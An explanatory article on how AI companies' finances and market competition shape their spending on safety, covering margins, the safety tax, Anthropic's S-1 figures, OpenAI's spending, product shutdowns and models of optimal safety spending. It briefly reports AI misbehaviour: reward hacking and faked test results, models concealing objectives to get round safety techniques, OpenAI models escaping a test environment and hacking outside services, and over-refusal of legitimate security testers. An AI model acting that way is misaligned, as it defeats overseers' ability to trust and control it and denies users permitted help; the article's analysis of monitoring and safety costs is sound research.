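# Economic sustainability of AI systems and how market pressure affects safety investment

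## What do economic viability and safety investment mean for an AI system?

An AI system or its maker is economically viable if it can cover its costs over time from revenue or durable outside funding. Safety investment is the money, computing power and staff time that a developer spends on making a system safer or finding out how safe it is, along with any release delay it accepts for those purposes. A private company pays for safety work out of the same revenue and investors' money that pay for its data centres and salaries, so when that money runs short, or a rival sells a similar product for less, managers have to decide how much of the safety work to keep.

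Most of the concern is about general-purpose AI models, which write text and computer code and increasingly carry out long tasks on their own. A few frontier developers (companies that train some of the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) compete to sell them. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, divides the risks of these models into three categories: malicious use, such as fraud and cyberattacks; malfunctions, which range from plain errors to a loss of human control; and systemic risks, such as effects on jobs.

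A company may notice no effect for years after it stops paying for safety tests, whereas it loses its product the same day it stops paying for computing power.

### The product and its maker

An AI product can earn more than it costs to supply while the company that makes it loses money. The newsletter Understanding AI explains the difference with two older companies. MoviePass sold a $9.95 cinema subscription and bought the tickets at full price. Subscribers typically watched more than $9.95 worth of films, so signing up more of them added to the loss. Amazon also lost money for years, but its losses came from expansion. It might pay $7 or $8 for a CD that it sold for $9.95. The relevant measure is gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of supplying the product.

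The main direct cost of an AI product is inference, the computing power a model uses to answer its users. The product is viable if its revenue covers inference and upkeep. For the maker to be viable, it must also fund the next model before competitors make the current one obsolete.

Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, applied both tests to OpenAI during the four months of 2025 when GPT-5 was its leading model. Using press reports and company statements, they estimated revenue of $6 billion and inference costs of $4 billion, which leaves a gross profit of about $2 billion. Salaries, marketing and administration used up nearly all of that. OpenAI had also spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before GPT-5's release. Revenue therefore roughly covered running costs but fell far short of also paying for development. The comparison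 is rough because research spending can't be cleanly divided between models, but the gap is large enough that the conclusion would hold even if the estimates were off by a good deal.

Growth explains much of AI companies' need for outside investment. *AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, considers a company with a 50 percent gross margin. If its size is steady, it can use half its computing power to serve customers, and their payments will also cover the other half, which goes to research. If instead it will need three times as much computing power next year, and wants to put as much into research now as it will then use for customers, research alone would take one and a half times all the computing power it has today, and outside investors would have to fund what customers' payments don't cover.

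Margins can improve quickly. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reported that Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was about twice its computing costs, based on the company's filing ahead of its public share sale. However, Anthropic cannot cancel most of its very large contracts for future capacity. Investors' willingness to wait for profits also helps fund AI companies, but it is conditional. *Don't get used to cheap AI* (Axios, 2026) described current prices as subsidised and predicted that public shareholders would demand growing earnings and wider margins.

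### What safety investment consists of

Safety work includes several activities whose costs fall at different times.

| Activity | What it involves | When the cost falls |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Studying why models misbehave and how to prevent it | Continuously, whatever the number of users |
| Safety training | Removing dangerous material from training data; training the model to refuse harmful requests | Once per model, with later updates |
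| Evaluation before release | Tests for dangerous abilities; red-teaming, in which testers attack the model to find its weaknesses | Once per model or major update |
| Delay | Sales forgone while a finished model waits for tests or safeguards | Once per release |
| Monitoring in use | Filters on requests and answers; checks on suspicious accounts | As long as the system runs, rising with use |
| Security | Protecting the model's files against theft and tampering | As long as the files exist |
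| Incident response | Investigating, reporting and repairing failures | A standing team, plus irregular large bills |
| Outside audit | Review of the model or the company by an independent body | Once per audit, repeated at intervals |

One-off and recurring costs are harder to separate than they appear in the table. A company that replaces its leading model every four months pays for three rounds of training and testing a year. Monitoring costs grow with sales. Bengio and colleagues note that content filters need extra computing power, and they suggest layering several imperfect safeguards, such as a safety-trained model with an input filter, an output filter and a separate monitor. Each layer adds to the monitoring overhead, which is the computing power used to watch a model as a share of the computing power used by the activity being watched. If a model uses 100 units to do its work and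 the filters use 5, the overhead is 5 percent.

Timing also affects which safety costs a company can cut. If a price war starts after a model is released, the company has already spent the money for testing it. The company can only save on monitoring, security, research and tests for the next model.

Some safety costs depend on events. Most frontier developers publish a safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities require which tests and safeguards. Under the version of OpenAI's framework that Bengio and colleagues summarise, if a model is rated "Critical", the company must halt further development until it has specified safeguards in place. The company cannot know in advance how much such a halt would cost. It is also unclear how much safety any of this spending yields, because Bengio and colleagues found only limited evidence on how well current practices work outside the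 laboratory.

### The safety tax

Safety work may also change the product. The safety tax, or alignment tax, is the extra cost, delay or lost performance of making a system safer. The alignment researcher Jan Leike, in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, divides it into lost performance, development expense, and the time needed to make a trained model safe enough to release. For example, a coding assistant trained to refuse requests for malicious software may also start refusing legitimate security testers, which is a loss of performance. Training it to distinguish the two takes staff and computing power, and perhaps another six weeks.

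Performance is the easiest part to measure. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax as

Δ = Φ(θ_pre) − Φ(θ_safe)

where Φ is the score on a set of general tests, θ_pre is the model before safety training and θ_safe is the model after it. A model that scored 80 before and 77 after would carry a tax of 3 points. The formula leaves out money and delay, which may matter more to the company.

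Researchers disagree about whether such a loss is unavoidable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) includes the word "inevitably" in its definition of the safety tax. It cites experiments in which training on human feedback made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and answering questions, and another in which larger gains in safety came with larger losses in general ability. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reviews several kinds of evidence and concludes that the studies measure different things, so researchers should test safety and usefulness together instead of assuming a loss. This seems the better reading, since a definition cannot settle an empirical question. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) also allows for an "alignment subsidy", where the work that makes a system better behaved makes it more capable too.

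The size of the tax matters because companies can skip the safety measures that impose it. As an extreme case, *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues that the world could avoid catastrophic harm from AI by building nothing more capable than the systems of 2010, but that many developers would go further anyway because the benefits are so large. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) proposes a method with a small tax, which is to add synthetic text to the data on which developers already train their models. It reports only a marginal effect on general abilities, and argues that developers are more likely to adopt a technique that is simple to implement and reduces performance only slightly.

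### Who bears the harm and who gets the benefit

A company may not pay even a low tax if the benefit goes to somebody else. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than those who make the decision. Bengio and colleagues give the example of AI systems that produce intimate images of people without their consent. The victims suffer psychological and social harm that does not appear in the accounts of the company that supplied the system.

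Bengio and colleagues also argue that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace. If a chatbot's bad advice costs a million people two dollars each, the damage totals two million dollars, but no single victim has a reason to hire a lawyer. If the damage takes ten years to appear, the managers who saved on testing will probably have moved on, and many of the shareholders will have sold. Harm from AI is particularly hard to trace because the developer, the firm that built the application, the business that deployed it and the user may all have contributed, and outsiders lack full information about how the developer managed the risk. Bengio and colleagues say only that companies "may not be sufficiently incentivised", and they do not estimate how large the shortfall is.

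Measurement is also a problem for the usual remedy, a tax on external harm. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that such a tax should in principle track the damage from each additional unit of the activity. Setting the tax this way requires being able to measure that damage.

Companies have a stronger incentive to invest in safety when failures harm a paying customer, as many AI failures do. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) analyses a model provider, the company that trains and rents out a model, and the downstream firms that build products on it. The downstream firms will pay higher fees for a safer model because accidents cost them money. The analysis does not cover catastrophic risks, where third parties would bear most of the loss.

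Much safety research is also a public good, because others can use it without paying and without using it up. If a company publishes a method for detecting attempts to trick a model into giving dangerous instructions, every rival can copy it without making it less effective. If the method costs 10 to develop and is worth 4 to each of five companies, it is worth 20 in all, but no company that developed it alone would recover the cost. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, expect markets to under-provide safety for this reason, as each company can wait for others to do the work. They add that the idea has limits, because skilled researchers and computing power are scarce and a company can keep them to itself. Some safety methods also make models more capable, which gives companies and governments a reason to keep them secret.

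Finally, developers can face a collective-action problem, in which they would all gain from shared restraint but each has an incentive to break it. Imagine two developers that finish competing models in the same month. Both would prefer three more months of testing, provided the other waits too. But if only one waits, the other can take its customers by releasing first. So both release, even though a serious accident with either model would hurt them both. Bengio and colleagues describe this pressure among companies, which risk losing market share to less cautious competitors if they delay release for more testing, and a similar pressure among countries.

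### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, an AI service takes in 100 a year and spends 85, including 10 on safety work, which leaves a profit of 15. A rival then cuts its prices by 10 percent.

The company could hold its price and lose some customers. If 60 of its 85 in costs vary with use, losing a quarter of its customers would reduce its profit to 5. Matching the rival's price and keeping every customer would also leave a profit of 5, because revenue would fall to 90 while costs stayed at 85. If the company expects to lose more than a quarter of its customers, matching the price is more profitable. After matching, it can recover all of its old profit by dropping the safety work.

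Suppose a serious accident would cause damage of 500. The company would bear 150 of this in lawsuits, repairs and lost business, and other people would bear the remaining 350. The chance of an accident is 1 percent a year with the safety work and 5 percent without it. The expected yearly loss is the damage multiplied by that chance.

| | Revenue | Safety work | Other costs | Profit before any accident | Company's expected accident loss | Other people's expected accident loss |
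|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the price cut | 100 | 10 | 75 | 15 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Matches the price, keeps the safety work | 90 | 10 | 75 | 5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Matches the price, drops the safety work | 90 | 0 | 75 | 15 | 7.5 | 17.5 |

Dropping the safety work saves the company 10 and raises its expected losses by 6, a net gain of 4, but it leaves other people 14 worse off. Even without the safety work, there is no accident in 95 years out of 100, and in those years the accounts show only the higher profit.

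The company had the same incentive before the price cut, when its revenue was 100 and dropping the safety work would also have gained it 4. But it was better able to resist. If it owes its lenders 8 a year, it could pay them and keep the safety work on its earlier profit of 15, but it cannot do both on a profit of 5. Weak finances also reduce how much the owners can lose. If the company has only 50, it cannot pay 150, so dropping the safety work adds 2 to the owners' expected loss instead of 6.

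With ample reserves, the company would have a purely financial reason to keep the safety work if it had to pay for more than 250 of the 500 in damage, or if dropping the work would lose it customers who bring in more than 4 a year in profit.

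## Does an AI system have to pay for itself to stay safe?

Some developers believe that safety depends on cautious developers succeeding commercially. They reason that safety research needs frontier models, which cost billions of dollars that only customers and investors will supply.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) makes the claim about research and gives four reasons for working on the largest models. The most serious dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods, such as debate, in which models argue against each other, work only on large models. Researchers need to see how a method's results change as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence of it will probably come only from work on them.

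OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit that relied on donations. In March 2019, *OpenAI LP* announced a new company that could take investors' money and would cap their returns. OpenAI said it expected to spend billions of dollars on cloud computing, staff and AI supercomputers, and that no existing legal form let it raise that much while keeping to its mission.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, calls commercial success "central to our mission". It says that this success allows the company to do research on frontier models and gives it more influence over public policy and industry norms. The argument about influence would still hold if a donor paid all of Anthropic's bills. The document also concedes that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial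 pressure, and it defends Anthropic's strategy as a response to the world as it is.

### How well the argument holds

The argument assumes that powerful AI is coming whatever one company does. Askell and Carlsmith state this assumption and describe Anthropic's strategy as a bet. If a careful company's entry speeds up everyone else, its safety research also has to make up for that. Anthropic recognised this danger in 2023. It had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research, and began to release Claude only when the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Anthropic could hold back a product that customers might have paid for because it had investors' money.

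Some safety research needs access to frontier models. The Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman wrote in *The Checklist* that the company's safety work depends largely on its access to frontier technology, which it could lose through a shortage of computing power, a failed training run or a missed change in methods. But a university group or an outside evaluator can study a frontier model without owning it if the developer gives them access, and a good deal of published research uses smaller models that anyone can download. Outsiders have much more trouble changing how a frontier model is trained or examining it months before release.

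Since 2023 there has been another reason to be near the frontier. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its models increasingly perform its research, including safety research. A safety team with weaker models may therefore work more slowly, though it could rent a strong model as an ordinary customer unless the developer kept its best models for internal use.

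Staying at the frontier is expensive. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development in the first half of 2026, about four times the $2.4 billion it cost to serve customers. The $9.7 billion covers research of every kind, so it shows the cost of building frontier models but not the cost of studying their safety.

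Customers and investors may not be the only possible funders of frontier AI. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculated that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion. On those figures, it had reached the frontier using customer revenue and only about $10 billion of outside money. A large government could afford that. Anthropic observed in 2023 that training a leading model cost far less than the Hubble Space Telescope or the Large Hadron Collider, both of which were publicly funded. So frontier AI is privately funded more because private funders were willing to pay than because only they could. A public developer would need much more money to match the computing contracts that companies are signing now, but it might not need to match them if its purpose were research rather than mass sales.

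Even if every step holds, the argument only supports earning enough to stay near the frontier, not as much as possible. How much is enough depends on what rivals do. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's S-1 as a plan to use AI to speed up the development of better AI, in which the company expects to lose to competitors if the plan fails. On that reading, the necessary budget grows each time a competitor advances, and a case for staying solvent can become a case for moving as fast as everyone else.

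### Is viability necessary, sufficient or only helpful?

"Safety depends on viability" can mean that an AI system must be financially viable to be safe, that a viable system will be safe, or that money makes safety easier to achieve. The evidence for each of these claims is very different.

A model that runs on a company's servers needs computing power, filters, security and people who respond when something goes wrong. Somebody has to pay for these as long as the model is in use, so a hosted system can keep running safely only if it has lasting funding. That money could come from a government or a charity instead of sales. A system without lasting funding can still be safe if its owner can withdraw it. For example, a company might run a chatbot at a loss for three years and then shut it down properly without the chatbot ever having harmed anyone.

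An AI system that pays for itself is not necessarily safe. The company in the invented example above stood to gain by dropping its safety work even while its profits were healthy. A company also cannot buy a safety method that nobody has discovered. Anthropic had more than $100 billion in reserve when it disclosed in its S-1 that its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well they are aligned "may decline as a result".

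The claim that money helps is the most plausible of the three. A company with reserves can delay a release or turn down a customer without risking its payroll. Anthropic refused to give the US government blanket permission to use its models for any lawful purpose, because that would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. According to Nolan's account of the risk factors, in February 2026 President Trump announced a ban on Anthropic's products across the federal government, and the Department of War designated the company a national security risk. A company that depended on federal contracts would have found it much harder to refuse. But this is only one case, and it does not show that a poorer Anthropic would have given in.

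There is also some evidence that investors can discourage safety spending, even when a company's wealth makes it easier to pay for. Mowshowitz, who follows Anthropic closely, thinks that its S-1 played down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to bear real costs for safety. Investors prefer not to hear that a company might give up revenue. If Anthropic did soften its language for them, that suggests its managers expected the subject to be unwelcome, but it is weak evidence of how the company will act later.

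### The finances of Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's finances became public when it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October 2026. In the first half of the year, its operations brought in $3.93 billion more cash than they used, according to Tully. After $482 million of spending on equipment and other long-lived assets, about $3.45 billion remained. The company also reported a loss of about $80 billion for the same six months, but nearly all of this was an accounting entry. Anthropic had borrowed through notes that convert into shares, and the recorded value of this debt rose as the shares became more valuable.

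A week later Anthropic added figures for the third quarter. They show fast growth with a thinner margin.

| | April to June 2026 | July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | 144% | 47% |
| Operating expenses | $10.6 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Operating profit or loss | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |

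The adjusted margin excludes share-based pay and some charges for charitable giving. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the company attributed the loss to two items. It had bought $5.0 billion of computing power at short notice, which costs far more than capacity under a long contract, and it had recorded a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for a programme that matches donations. Without the donation charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion that quarter.

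Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic had $146.6 billion available in cash, short-term investments and unused credit at the end of September. It had also committed to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure, over a period that Rijo puts at roughly two decades. Spread evenly, the payments would come to about $45 billion a year, or two thirds of the company's annualized third-quarter revenue, though the real schedule is unlikely to be so even.

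OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 and took in $13 billion in revenue, according to *Financial Times* figures cited in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). About $19 billion went to research and development and close to $6 billion to sales and marketing. Revenue beat the company's target of $10 billion. Investors covered the $21 billion gap, then put in another $122 billion in a funding round in early 2026.

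The two sets of figures are not directly comparable. OpenAI's come from press reports and cover an earlier year, and finances in this industry change quickly. In six months, Anthropic went from taking in less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on computing to taking in two dollars.

### Dependence on revenue

Revenue can also make a company less free. Once it has hired staff and signed computing contracts because it expects sales to grow, it needs that growth. Kahn quotes Anthropic telling investors that, to meet its commitments, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly."

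Anthropic's commitments to its suppliers are larger and firmer than its customers' commitments to it. About 80 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from business customers who pay according to use, and many customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice. Of the $630 billion in computing deals that Tully examined, 70 percent by value, or about $441 billion, cannot be cancelled. Kahn reports that customers had contracted for about $10.8 billion of future purchases as of June. Anthropic's fixed obligations were roughly forty times that amount.

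In a bad year, an AI company has to pay for computing power first, because a cloud provider can sue over an unpaid bill. Managers then look for savings among the costs they can still change, including the safety budget, since a safety team usually has no legal claim to its funding. Prices are already under some pressure. According to Nolan's report on the third quarter, lower prices on new models and contractual discounts took about $600 million off revenue compared with the second quarter. That is around 3.5 percent of the quarter's sales, which is modest for a company growing this fast but would matter much more if growth stopped.

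Anthropic is trying to reduce the mismatch by offering discounts to customers who sign multi-year contracts with minimum payments. Its founders and a separate trust also hold most of the voting power, which may protect managers from impatient shareholders, but the company must still honor its computing contracts.

Defenders of the commercial route can reply that every source of money creates dependence. A laboratory with one large donor has to keep that donor happy, and a public laboratory can lose its budget after an election. Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers paying at least $100,000 a year by the end of September, so few of them can dictate terms alone. When it lost federal business, it still had its other customers. A broad customer base limits dependence on any one customer, but it does not help when the whole market turns down and many customers cut their spending in the same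 quarter.

### If funding tightened

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) had estimated a price of $70 to $78 a share. The shares sold for $83, and the sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Constantin's *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (2026) reported that trading opened 34 percent higher, at $111.50. That gain went to the buyers, not to Anthropic. Investors were evidently willing to fund at least one leading developer on generous terms.

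A later fall in the share price would make the company's next round of funding more expensive, though it would not take cash out of the company. It would also reduce the value of employees' shares, which make up much of the pay at technology companies, so researchers might leave or ask for higher salaries. A developer with larger reserves could withstand these pressures for longer.

Even if Anthropic lost all its revenue overnight and kept spending at its third-quarter rate, the $146.6 billion it had available in September would last about two years, and the money from the share sale would add roughly one more. The growth of spending matters more than the size of the reserve. OpenAI's $122 billion would cover a yearly gap of $21 billion for almost six years, but if the gap doubled every year from its 2025 level, and OpenAI had received the full amount at the start of 2026, the money would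 run out just before the end of 2027.

Judging by these figures, neither company would have to stop its safety work within months for lack of cash. The greater risk is that managers make cuts well before the cash runs out. A company that expects a shortfall in two years will start saving now, beginning with whatever it can cancel. For Anthropic in 2026, that includes the expensive computing power it rents at short notice, which it plans to replace with cheaper long-term capacity. The change will lower its costs while sales are growing, but it will leave less computing to cancel in a downturn, so more of any savings would have to come from staff, research and safeguards.

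Tighter funding could also make AI development safer in one respect. Anthropic uses much more computing power to develop new models than to serve its customers, so a cut could mainly slow the development of more capable systems. A developer that stopped training new models could pay to monitor its existing ones from current sales, at least until customers left for better products. Whether a funding shortage harms safety therefore depends on which budget shrinks. People who argue that commercial success must come first tend to overlook this because they treat staying at the frontier as a condition of all safety work.

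### When the maker fails

When small companies without such reserves fail, their customers can lose a product in days. Embodied sold a robot called Moxie for about $800 as a companion for children aged five to ten. Moxie relied on language models in the cloud to hold conversations. In December 2024, Ars Technica reported that Embodied had told customers it was closing because an investor had pulled out of a funding round, and that the robots would soon stop working. The company could not promise refunds, and it gave parents a letter to help them explain the loss to their children.

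Embodied's closure removed some risks, such as the robot giving a child bad advice, because the robot could no longer talk. It also ended a service that some families relied on and left nobody at the company to answer for the effect on the children. Embodied later released OpenMoxie, software that lets owners run the robot from a home computer. Parents with the necessary skill could keep using the robot, but they became responsible for updates and for checking what it told their child.

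The Argus II, a retinal implant that gave blind people a limited form of artificial vision, shows what can happen when people still depend on a device that its maker can no longer support. Eliza Strickland and Mark Harris reported in *Their Bionic Eyes Are Now Obsolete and Unsupported* (2022) that the maker, Second Sight, stopped producing the implant in 2019 and dismissed most of its staff in 2020, when it nearly became insolvent. More than 350 people had the company's implants. Many of the devices still worked, but owners could no longer count on repairs or technical help, and some relied on leftover spare parts. Switching the implant off did not solve the problem, because it was in the eye and removing it required surgery.

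An AI service in a hospital or a power company would fall somewhere between the robot and the implant. The operator could turn it off, but staff might no longer have the skills or equipment to work without it, so a sudden shutdown could cause accidents. A planned shutdown needs several months of funding so that engineers can keep monitoring the old system while customers find a replacement.

Shutting down a hosted model stops new misuse through that service, but the model's files still exist. Creditors may want to sell them, and the buyer may not keep the original safeguards. The files may also become easier to steal. Askell and Carlsmith write that Anthropic has promised to preserve the files of the models it has released for as long as the company exists, with rare exceptions, and will try to preserve them even after that. Their reasons concern the models' possible interests. Keeping the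 files after the company's revenue ended would also require somebody to pay for secure storage.

### Models that run without a maintainer

An open-weight model is one whose files the developer has published, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. Those copies keep working if the developer goes bankrupt, which is an advantage for firms that have built products on the model. These firms can also repair the model themselves or pay someone else to do so.

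The same independence makes a dangerous model hard to withdraw. Nobody can recall the copies or see all the requests sent to them. If researchers find a way to make the model produce harmful instructions, a maintainer can publish a corrected version, but users have to choose to install it, and those who want the harmful instructions will not. If nobody maintains the model, there may be no corrected version.

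| | Hosted model, service closed | Device still in use, maker gone | Open-weight model, no maintainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates | No longer needed | Stop | Stop, unless users write their own |
| Monitoring | Ends with the service | Stops if the maker did it | Left to whoever runs each copy |
| Responsible party | An administrator, for a time | Often none | Whoever runs each copy |
| Risks that end | New misuse through the service | Those that needed the maker's servers | Almost none |
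| Risks that remain | Theft or sale of the files; loss of a service people need | Faults that nobody repairs | Known weaknesses; copies without safeguards |

A developer's staying in business does less for safety when it has published a model's files than when it hosts the model itself. A rich developer cannot monitor private copies much better than a bankrupt one. It can fund research on weaknesses, warn users and release better versions, which helps users who want to be careful. For other users, safety depends mainly on the work the developer paid for before it published the files.

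AI models become less dangerous in some ways as they age. A model from several years ago adds little to what a criminal can already do with newer ones, and defenders have had time to adapt. But an old model in a forgotten customer-service system can keep leaking data or giving wrong answers for years, and because it costs little to run, no one has a financial reason to look at it.

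## How much is spent on AI safety, and how much would be enough?

Frontier developers disclose far less about their safety spending than about their revenue. The most direct figure is Anthropic's estimate that safety work took about 6 percent of the computing power it used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026, reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Anthropic released the estimate in September in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, along with other figures meant to let outsiders follow the work inside AI companies. The estimate is the company's own and covers a single week, but Anthropic plans to bring in independent evaluators to check such figures.

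If the July week was typical, 6 percent of the $9.7 billion that Anthropic spent on research computing in the first half of 2026 went to safety, or about $580 million. This excludes salaries and probably the cost of running filters on customers' requests, which is not research.

Anthropic also warned that the share of computing power used for safety does not directly measure how much effort goes into it. Safety research usually needs less computing power than training frontier models, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Ten researchers who read a model's conversations by hand use hardly any computing power but may cost several million dollars a year.

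Neither analysts' breakdowns of Anthropic's S-1 nor press figures for OpenAI's 2025 spending show safety research separately. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, quotes Anthropic's description of its computing power as "a single, fungible pool" that it allocates among research, model development, customers and internal use. The same chips may be used to test a safeguard in the morning and train a new model in the afternoon, so a company has to classify each computing job to work out how much of its computing power goes to safety.

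### Why the total is hard to define

Many of those jobs make a model both safer and more useful. OpenAI, for example, trains its models not to reward hack, which means getting a high score in training without doing what the task was meant to achieve. A coding model that fakes its test results is dangerous if it controls important software. It is also a bad product, so a company would want to fix it even if it cared only about sales.

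Estimates of safety spending can differ several-fold depending on what counts as safety work. Suppose a developer spends 4 percent of its research computing power on work that only improves safety and 12 percent on work that improves both safety and usefulness. It could truthfully report a safety share of 4 percent or 16 percent.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a strict rule that counts any work that makes models more capable as capability research, even if it also makes them safer. The developer in the example would have to report 4 percent. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would also rather count some harmless work as capability research than let capability research pass as something else, because they consider the boundary too fuzzy for anyone to sort every activity by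 its real effect.

Both proposals come from people who want to limit capability research. A strict rule suits that purpose, but it works less well for measuring safety effort because it excludes some of a company's most valuable safety work. Until developers agree on a rule, a company that reports 10 percent may be doing less safety work than one that reports 5 percent.

### What monitoring and incidents cost

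Monitoring is one of the few safety activities with a published cost estimate. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) estimates that the company's new system for monitoring its own models uses roughly 20 percent as much computing as the inference it monitors, though the figure varies substantially between kinds of work. The system covers tests and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) that involve tools and a model at least as capable as one called Sol. It also covers all tool use by Astra, a stronger model that was then unreleased. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, a spokesperson said that the cost came from internal research and that customers would not pay for it.

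The 20 percent is a share of the computing used by the monitored models, not of all the company's computing. If a developer has 100 units of computing power and uses 30 to run monitored models, monitoring takes 20 percent of 30, which is 6 units, or 6 percent of the total. If computing makes up 70 percent of the company's costs, monitoring takes about 4 percent of its budget. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* described the 20 percent as "a fifth of an advanced computing cluster", but even a cluster used only for monitored work and its monitoring would need 20 units of monitoring for every 100 units of work, or a sixth of the 120 units in total.

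OpenAI did not say how much of its computing the system covers, so outsiders cannot calculate the overhead as a share of the company's total computing. It would be 2 percent if the system covers 10 percent of the total, and 12 percent if it covers 60 percent.

Incidents add irregular costs. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked five services, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that experts estimated the computing power for the investigation cost between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI spent about $15 million every four hours in 2025. The disruption to research probably cost much more than the investigation. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" from tightening its security, which included pausing some training for two weeks, but it gave no amount, and the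 total cost is unknown.

### OpenAI's 2023 pledge

In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years, for research on how to align superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people), not for monitoring. It dissolved the team doing this research in May 2024. That month, *Fortune* reported that the team had never received close to the promised amount and that the company's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for more computing power.

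The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it was based on the computing power OpenAI had in 2023. For example, if a company has 100 units of computing power and its total doubles every year, it will have 800 units after three years. If it pledged 20 of the original 100 units to safety, it could keep that promise with only 2.5 percent of its new total.

### Jones's model of what society should spend

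None of these figures shows how much would be enough. The Stanford economist Charles Jones tried to calculate it from the size of the danger in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025). He assumes that advanced AI will arrive, with some chance of killing everyone, and works out what share of income a society should give up to reduce that chance.

The calculation starts with the value of a life, which US government agencies put at about $10 million when deciding whether a safety rule is worth its cost. The average American consumes about $56,000 of goods and services a year, so a life is worth roughly 180 years of consumption. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual GDP per person.

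At the best level of spending, Jones shows, the following holds:

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

Here s is the share of income spent on reducing the risk, δ is the risk, and v is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. η is the effectiveness of spending, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. With the deliberately low values η = 0.01, δ = 1 percent and v = 180, the right-hand side is 0.018, so society should spend about 1.8 percent of GDP.

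This is only a first approximation, because effectiveness changes as spending grows. In the full model, the risk after spending is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−kx)

where x is the yearly share of income spent, δ₀ is the risk without any spending, and φ is the part of the risk that money could ever remove. The number k shows how quickly spending removes that part. Jones calculates it from the length of the period before the danger arrives and from the fraction of the removable risk that one full year of GDP would eliminate. In his main case, the risk is 1 percent, money could remove half of it at most, a year of GDP would eliminate half of that half, and the danger arrives in ten years. Society should then spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade, which would lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent.

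In a case with half the risk, 0.5 percent, spending could remove 0.25 percentage points. The danger is ten years away, so people will have less of their lives left by then, and Jones also discounts the future slightly. These two adjustments lower the value of a remaining life from 180 years of consumption to about 122. Removing the whole 0.25 points would therefore be worth 0.0025 × 122, or about 30 percent of a year's income. With k at 6.93, the first dollar of spending buys 6.93 × 0.305, or about $2.11 worth of safety.

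Each extra dollar spent on safety reduces risk by less, since spending removes the easiest risks first. Giving up each dollar also hurts more, since people have less left to live on. Once spending reaches 8.3 percent of income, the next dollar buys about $1.19 worth of safety, and giving it up hurts about 1.19 times as much as giving up the first dollar did. Society should stop increasing spending at that point, where the risk is 0.39 percent.

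The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Each row of the table changes only one assumption from the main case, where the result is 15.8 percent.

| Assumption (main case) | Lower value | Best share of GDP | Higher value | Best share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk without spending (1%) | 0.5% | 8.3% | 2% | 23.2% |
| Part of the risk that money could remove (50%) | 20% | 5.9% | 80% | 20.8% |
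| Part of that which a year of GDP would remove (50%) | 20% | 7.2% | 80% | 12.5% |
| Value of a life ($10 million) | $5 million | 8.3% | $15 million | 20.2% |
| Years until the danger arrives (10) | 5 | 16.9% | 20 | 10.2% |

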